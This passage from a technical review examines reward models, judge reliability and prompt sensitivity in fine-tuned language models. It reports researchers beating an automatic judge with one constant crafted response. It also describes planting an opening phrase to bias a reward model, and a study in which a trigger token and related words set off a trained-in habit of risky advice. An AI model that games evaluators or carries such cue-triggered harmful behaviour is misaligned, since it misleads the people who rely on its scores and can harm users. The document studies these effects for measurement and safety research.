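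The paper also estimates the three parts directly by jointly analyzing scores for matched and mismatched pairs. Whether a response was paired with its own prompt mattered 4 to 18 times as much as which response it was. But this effect has little influence on comparisons in ordinary preference data. If both responses are on topic, both get the bonus for matching the prompt, and it cancels like c(x), so the choice between them can still depend mostly on style.

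Reward models don't seem to need mismatched training data to detect a mismatch. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,667 comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt. The trained model scored responses about two standard deviations lower when they were paired with the wrong prompt. The comparisons contained no penalty for mismatches, so the model presumably got much of this ability from earlier training, as the base models in the response-only studies did.

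Another experiment used shuffling to measure how much c(x), the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, helps. It has no effect when a reward model chooses between responses to one prompt, but it matters when a developer keeps the best 30% of responses across many prompts. The two researchers trained reward models on human ratings, with each prompt's average rating as a separate target. They matched the averages to the right prompts, shuffled them between prompts, or left them out.

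| Prompt averages in training (1.7-billion-parameter model) | Human rating of the selected 30%, from 0 to 4 | Correct choices between responses to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| Random selection | 2.85 | – |

Correct averages improved selection by about 0.11 points over both controls, although the model trained without averages was slightly better within each prompt. A test that only compares responses to the same prompt would have missed this benefit.

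### Training on responses from other prompts

*RRM* adds mismatched responses to the training data so that a reward model can't rely on style alone. For each comparison, Liu and colleagues borrow the responses from two other examples. A prompt's own responses, whether preferred or rejected, count as better than any borrowed one, and any two borrowed responses count as tied. This makes 14 new comparisons for each original one.

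The ties most directly make a(y) useless. When neither a long response nor a short one fits the prompt, a score can predict a tie only if it gives no credit for length. In the other new comparisons, the same response wins with its own prompt and loses with a prompt from another pair, so no fixed score for that response can be right both times.

Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it and trained on 700,000 comparisons. They ran it on half of the new comparisons and kept those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. This added about 1.7 million examples out of roughly 4.9 million. Many of them may have been ties, which the ordinary model had not been trained to predict.

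| Test | Ordinary reward model | Trained with borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, all | 80.6 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO, length-corrected | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO, uncorrected | 41.1 | 43.3 |

RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The last two rows are for assistants trained with DPO on each reward model's choices. Most of the large improvement in those rows seems to come from removing a preference for length. The average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%. Ties contributed little, since the win rate without them was 51.7%.

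Liu and colleagues also added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to select responses with this opening, while the one trained with borrowed responses did so less often.

The added comparisons can't guarantee that a reward model will ignore style, though, because random responses, like random images, are easy to reject by topic. A reward model could give off-topic responses a score of zero and on-topic ones a large bonus plus some credit for length. It would get all the ties right and always prefer a prompt's own response to a borrowed one, but it would still favour the longer of two on-topic responses. The paper's proof that its data remove the influence of features like length doesn't rule out this score, which depends on the prompt.

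### When only the prompt decides

A stricter test needs several good, on-topic responses and a prompt that determines which is best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of such responses and prompts. For each set, language models wrote four responses that differed in properties such as formality, length and technical detail. Another model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to a different response. In a set about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use with teenagers at a community workshop.

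This design makes a(y) useless. A score that ignores the prompt picks the same response all four times, so it is right for exactly one prompt in four. It also gets exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. Three of the reward models in the *Poolwise* test were also among the 24 systems that Zhou and Li tested:

| Reward model | Own prompt beats four random prompts (chance 20%) | Picks the right response of four (chance 25%) | Right in pairs (chance 50%) |
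|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 99% | 49.2% | 70.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 99% | 45.3% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 88% | 39.3% | 62.7% |

Preference training, reward models and judges all use the prompt, but they detect responses on the wrong topic far more reliably than responses in the wrong style. The best result among the 24 systems was 49.3%, from Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model that Zhou and Li asked to rank the responses. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark itself, because models wrote the prompts and more than one response may suit some of them.

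The DPO-trained version of Tulu 3 picked the right response only 31.1% of the time. If its scores are relative to its starting model, as DPO scores usually are, they exclude any ability the starting model already had to match style to a request. The low figure would then mean that preference training added little to that ability, and the assistant might still write in the style a user asks for. One smaller judge that rated each response separately scored 20.0%, which is below chance, probably because it often gave two responses the same rating. The benchmark counts such ties as failures.

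### A constant response that beat the judge

The language models that judge win rates can give high scores to responses that ignore the prompt entirely. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues answered every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0 with the same text, which achieved a win rate of 86.5% even after the benchmark's correction for length. A high win rate alone therefore can't prove that a model's responses depend on the prompt.

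The result is much weaker evidence against the win rates of ordinary fine-tuned models, because Zheng's group crafted their text to fool the judge. Response-only training had no access to a judge's verdicts, so it could not teach a model to do this. Human raters also accepted most responses from An's response-only models, and a person would quickly notice if every reply were the same irrelevant text.

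A judge's preference for a certain style is also less of a problem when both models have learned from the same responses, as in the comparisons between response-only and matched training, because neither model gains much from it. The greater risk in those comparisons is that the judge misses real differences, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a 70-billion-parameter judge agreed with human ratings on 78% of 252 pairs. If a judge is right 78% of the time and its errors are random, a model that is truly better on 38% of prompts would win 0.78 × 38% + 0.22 × 62% = 43% of comparisons, about the rate that Hewitt's response-only models achieved. The true win rates of those models may therefore have been somewhat further from 50% than the measured ones.

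This problem is worst when two models are very similar. In another experiment in *Poolwise*, two judges compared lightly trained models with their starting model, once in each order. One judge gave a consistent verdict on only 22% to 27% of prompts, and the other on 8% to 12%. When verdicts are this inconsistent, averaging the two orders produces a win rate near 50% whether or not the models differ.

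Shuffling could directly test whether a judge uses the prompts. A researcher would move one model's responses to other prompts, leave its opponent's in place and rerun the comparison. If the judge uses the prompts, an ordinary assistant should lose almost every time. A constant response would keep its 86.5% win rate, because shuffling identical texts changes nothing, and the unchanged rate would reveal it.

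## What prompt sensitivity shows about tuned models

*Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's output or score varies when the prompt changes. A constant response, like the one that fooled the AlpacaEval judge, has none because it stays the same whatever the prompt. Researchers usually treat low sensitivity as good, which is right only for prompt changes that keep the intent. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of sensitivity to such changes, argues that users generally prefer a less sensitive model to a highly sensitive one with similar benchmark scores. When the intent changes, as when a user asks for a cake recipe instead of a tiramisu recipe, the response should change too.

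Prompt changes therefore allow two tests. A rewording test changes the words but keeps the meaning, so a good model's output should stay the same. A meaning test changes the meaning, ideally with few changes to the words, and the output should change to fit. A model that ignored its prompts would pass every rewording test and fail every meaning test, and complete shuffled-pair training leads to such a model. If fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to wording, the model may have become better at recognising what instructions mean, or it may have started ignoring them.

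The choice of measure also matters. Many studies score a model on the same questions with several wordings and report the standard deviation of the scores, which can miss changes in individual answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with each of two wordings, the standard deviation is zero, but the results could still differ on as many as 60 questions, with 30 right only under one wording and 30 right only under the other. The variation ratio, an earlier measure that *POSIX* describes, avoids this by counting how many responses to the same question differ from the most common one.

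### Ten wordings before and after fine-tuning

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) measured how sensitive the same models were to the wording of an instruction before and after fine-tuning. The models had to decide whether a passage answers a search query and reply *Relevant* or *Irrelevant*. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, all with the same instruction, and tested with ten other wordings of it. For each wording, the model ranked 100 passages per query, and the ranking received a score from 0 to 1, which was higher when relevant passages were near the top. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ten scores.

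Each model trained once with a short instruction and once with a long one that defines relevance in detail.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After training with the short instruction | After training with the long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

Fine-tuning cut sensitivity by more than half in the two smaller models, mainly by improving results with the wordings that had worked badly. After training with the short instruction, the smallest model's score rose from 0.200 to 0.480 with its worst wording, but only from 0.475 to 0.542 with its best.

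Neither change in the 8-billion-parameter model is statistically reliable, although the difference between its two tuned versions is. The apparent increase after training with the long instruction comes mostly from one of the ten wordings, a bare question asking whether the passage answers the query. Without that wording, the sensitivity calculated from average scores is about 0.013 both before and after training. Two other models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, also changed little, but both started below 0.02 and so had less sensitivity to lose.

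Choi further trained released models that were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a base model is first trained to be an assistant.

The training data also leave the cause of the improvement unclear. Every example had the same instruction, so the instruction couldn't help a model predict which label came next, and the loss didn't reward the model for using it. A tuned model might understand all ten wordings equally well, or it might judge relevance whenever it gets a query and a passage, regardless of the instruction. Either would lower the sensitivity and raise the average score. An instruction with a different meaning, such as one that swaps the two labels, would distinguish these explanations, but all ten test instructions meant the same thing. Choi lists task specialisation and changes in instruction processing as possible causes but doesn't choose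 between them.

### When the scoring method creates the sensitivity

Choi also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on a second task, matching products to searches, and scored its answers in two ways. One method read the label from the model's written answer. The other took whichever of the two labels had the higher probability. With written answers, sensitivity rose from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. With label probabilities, it went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers can't explain the difference between the two methods.

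These differences are at most 0.005, and part of the increase comes from the choice of test wordings. The ten wordings for this task included the training instructions, and each tuned model wrote its most accurate answers with the instruction it was trained on. When that instruction is left out, the sensitivity calculated from average scores for written answers falls from about 0.012 to 0.008 for one tuned model and rises from about 0.012 to 0.015 for the other. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to wording, but it suggests that the model became somewhat dependent on the exact instruction it was trained on.

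Scoring had a far larger effect in *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. The usual automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the answer options. By this method, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged across the templates from 0.25, about what guessing would give with four options, to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

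The ranking of models became more stable too. For four open models on the same questions, the average correlation between the rankings from two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, where the automatic scorer already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, the correlation was 0.96 with either method. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from scoring rather than from the models.

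Human checks by Hua and colleagues show that some prompt sensitivity remains. For each benchmark, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 73% of the questions. This share was 88% on a set of short factual questions but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. So the template changed whether the answer was correct on about a quarter of all questions and almost half of the difficult ones. Hua and colleagues describe this as minimal variation. The average score varies little because gains and losses cancel, but for a user who asks one question, the template can determine whether the answer is correct.

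### Exact requirements in different words

In an October 2026 audit, *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues gave thirteen models from seven providers 100 short questions and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, with each length used equally often. A program can check the length by counting words, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. The table gives averages for eleven of the thirteen, where N is the required number of words.

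| Wording of the requirement | Answers of the right length | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |

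A baseline model that wrote eight words every time would be right on 25% of the questions and off by 2.25 words on average. Any model whose answer length was unrelated to the requested number could expect to be right at most 25% of the time. With the plain wording, the models were right almost twice as often as that, so they clearly used the number. With the last wording, they were hardly more accurate than the baseline, and their average error was larger. These are averages over models that differed widely, however, so some models may have handled the last wording well.

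Negative phrasing explains only part of the drop. Across nine models, 54.9% of answers were correct with the plain wording and 33.8% with the last wording in the table. With a positive sentence that puts the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", 36.7% were correct. The double negative at the top of the table did not reduce accuracy. One possible reason is that the two best wordings both contain the phrase *using exactly N words*, which the models may know from training, but the audit doesn't test this.

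Wording also changed which model looked best. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs switched order compared with the plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth. Zhan and colleagues also found that readers could agree unanimously that instructions meant an exact count while the models' results differed substantially.

These models fail the rewording test because their performance changes with the wording of the prompt, which is evidence that the prompt affects them. A model that ignored the prompt would do equally badly with all six wordings, so low sensitivity to wording alone doesn't show that a model understands anything.

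### Permuted and nonsense instructions

Researchers can also keep the task and give the model an instruction that doesn't describe it. The question behind such tests is the title of a 2022 paper by Webson and Pavlick, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*

Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025), in *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, tried this on tuned models. They fine-tuned the base models Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B without any instruction on four sequence labelling tasks, in which a model labels parts of a sentence, such as the names of people and places. They trained some versions with up to ten solved examples in each prompt and others with none. At test time, they added the task's usual instruction, the same instruction with its words shuffled, or a passage of unrelated text.

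Adding an instruction at test time considerably lowered the scores of models trained without solved examples. It had less effect on models trained with examples, which scored about the same with different instructions and with none. Dukić and colleagues conclude that training with examples removes sensitivity to the instruction. Dukić's doctoral thesis, *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), which includes the experiment, likewise concludes that good results don't require an instruction during training.

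This result is compatible with the models understanding instructions. Each model had trained on only one task, so it already knew what to do. The group also restricted the output at test time to a fixed format and to that task's own labels, so even a model that understood the instruction perfectly could not have switched to another task. Unrelated text contains no request for a different task, so carrying on with the usual one is the sensible response.

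Adding an instruction probably does harm more through its format than its meaning. Models that had never trained with text in that position did worse when some appeared there, even when it described their task correctly. Response-only models face the same difficulty. The tuned models still depended on the rest of the prompt, so ignoring an instruction doesn't mean ignoring the whole prompt. Mistral-7B scored about 93 out of 100 on finding names, which it could not do without using the sentence.

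### Instructions that go against training

A harder test asks a tuned model for something it would not normally do. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for conventions in fine-tuning data, such as tidy lists and correct answers, and wrote instructions that reverse them. The benchmark's 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight categories. Language models judge the responses, and the group reports that these judges agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

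The table gives English scores, in percent, for the best of the 22 models and for two versions of a large Qwen3 model. The thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Category | o3-high | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction: noticing that none of the listed answers is right | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional flaws: making a set number of typing errors, for instance | 88 | 57 | 36 |
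| Code without comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Unusual formatting: ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraphs, for instance | 68 | 58 | 22 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers: getting only five of ten easy questions right, for instance | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Instructional induction: problems that invite a standard solution | 71 | 40 | 47 |
| Instructions modified partway through | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | 82 | 69 | 52 |
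| Overall | 76 | 54 | 40 |

The non-thinking Qwen model ranked fifth among the compared models on IFEval and fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. The Inverse IFEval paper calls this cognitive inertia and attributes it to fine-tuning. That is plausible, but the study included no base models. Ordinary text also contains many correct answers and paragraph breaks, so some of these habits may come from pretraining.

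A failure on this benchmark doesn't show that a model ignored the instruction either. Under the product formula, a request for plain prose can have its full effect and still be outweighed by a strong style factor that favours lists, as in the earlier example where the model named a capital in almost every reply. To find out whether fine-tuning weakened the effect of the request, a researcher would have to measure the odds of a list with and without the request, in both the base model and the tuned one.

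Written reasoning seems to help models overcome such habits. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 can answer with or without it and scored highest with reasoning turned on. Since this is one model in two modes, fine-tuning can't have erased its ability to follow these requests. The two Qwen versions show the same pattern overall, but they differ in both training and use of reasoning.

Question correction is an exception because it measures something other than instruction following. In one question, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must work out how many they make in 20 days. The right answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response would point out the mistake, but the prompt has no instruction to do so, and a model that picks the closest option is following the question as written. The thinking Qwen model's 6% in this category is therefore weak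 evidence about whether it follows unusual instructions, though it lowers the overall score.

Newer models do somewhat better. The *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores between 70.2 and 80.6 for five models. A few months later, ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reported 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.1 for its own Seed2.0 Lite. ByteDance researchers also helped create the benchmark. The top score is now about five points higher than in the original study, where the best scores were about 76 in both languages, but the best of these models still fail about a fifth of the requests.

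### Behaviour tied to a cue

A model can respond strongly to part of a prompt without understanding it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tried to confine an unwanted trait, giving risky advice, to a special context. They invented a new token to signal this context and trained base models on documents that described unsafe behaviour as belonging to that context. They then fine-tuned the models on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Ideally, the models would give such advice only when the token was present.

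This worked in part. Without the cue, their main model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts but not trained on the documents. But ordinary words with a related meaning could also bring the trait back. When the system prompt put the model in a mode named by one of three such words, the rate rose to between 38% and 51%. Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, the rate was zero with all of these prompts, so the fine-tuning must have created the effect.

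O'Brien and colleagues also tried negating the cue in system prompts for models trained by reinforcement learning. The negated cues often still triggered the trait, whereas a model that understood such a prompt would behave as if the cue were absent. Results varied widely between training runs. They conclude that the trait depended more on the token itself than on its meaning in context.

Meaning played some role, since the related words were not the cue the models had trained with. The models seem to have linked the trait to a group of associated words, often regardless of how the sentence used them. Part of the effect may also come from the sentence pattern, because all three test prompts named a mode and the neutral prompt did not. An unrelated word in the same pattern would have been a useful control.

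Even a feature unrelated to risk could become a cue for the trait by accompanying it in training. Some of the reinforcement learning combined requests for advice with detailed formatting requirements. When the group later added formatting requirements to other questions, unwanted behaviour became more common.

Such behaviour is conditional in the sense of p(y | x), because the cue raises the probability of certain responses. The cue and those responses therefore have positive pointwise mutual information (PMI), and a model could pass a response-ranking test by using the cue alone. A shuffled-pair control would show whether the model had learned the link from the pairing of cue and trait, but not whether it had learned what the cue means or only which word to react to.

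### Combining the two tests

Rewording and meaning tests are most useful together, on the same model and the same part of the prompt:

| When the words change but the meaning doesn't | When the meaning changes but most words don't | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The output stays the same | The output changes to fit | The model uses the meaning |
| The output stays the same | The output stays the same | The model ignores this part of the prompt, or other parts determine the output |
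| The output changes | The output changes to fit | The model uses the meaning but handles some wordings badly |
| The output changes | The output stays the same | The model reacts to particular words |

With the plain wording, the word-count results fit the third row, since answers depended on the requested number as well as on the phrasing. O'Brien's models fall between the second row and the fourth. Their behaviour changed when the cue was removed, but often stayed the same when a synonym replaced the cue or when the prompt negated it. Those last two tests alone would have suggested that the models ignored the prompt, so a full test should also include a version of the prompt without the relevant part.

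Choi's models could belong to the first row or the second, because the experiment has only a rewording test. The missing half would be easy to add. The ranking there already uses the difference log p(*Relevant*) − log p(*Irrelevant*) for each passage. A researcher could compute it once with the normal instruction and once with an instruction that swaps the labels, then subtract:

effect of meaning = [log p(*Relevant*) − log p(*Irrelevant*)] with the normal instruction − [log p(*Relevant*) − log p(*Irrelevant*)] with the swapped instruction

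The result should be clearly positive for a passage that answers the query and clearly negative for one that doesn't. A model that ignores the instruction gets zero in both cases. A general preference for one label cancels out, as in the earlier comparison of four probabilities.

If sensitivity to wording fell after fine-tuning but the effect stayed as large, the model would have become better at recognising the same request in different words. If the effect also shrank towards zero, the model would have become steadier by relying less on the instruction. None of the studies described here makes this before-and-after comparison. It would be especially informative for three copies of one base model, one trained on matched pairs, one on shuffled pairs and one on responses alone.
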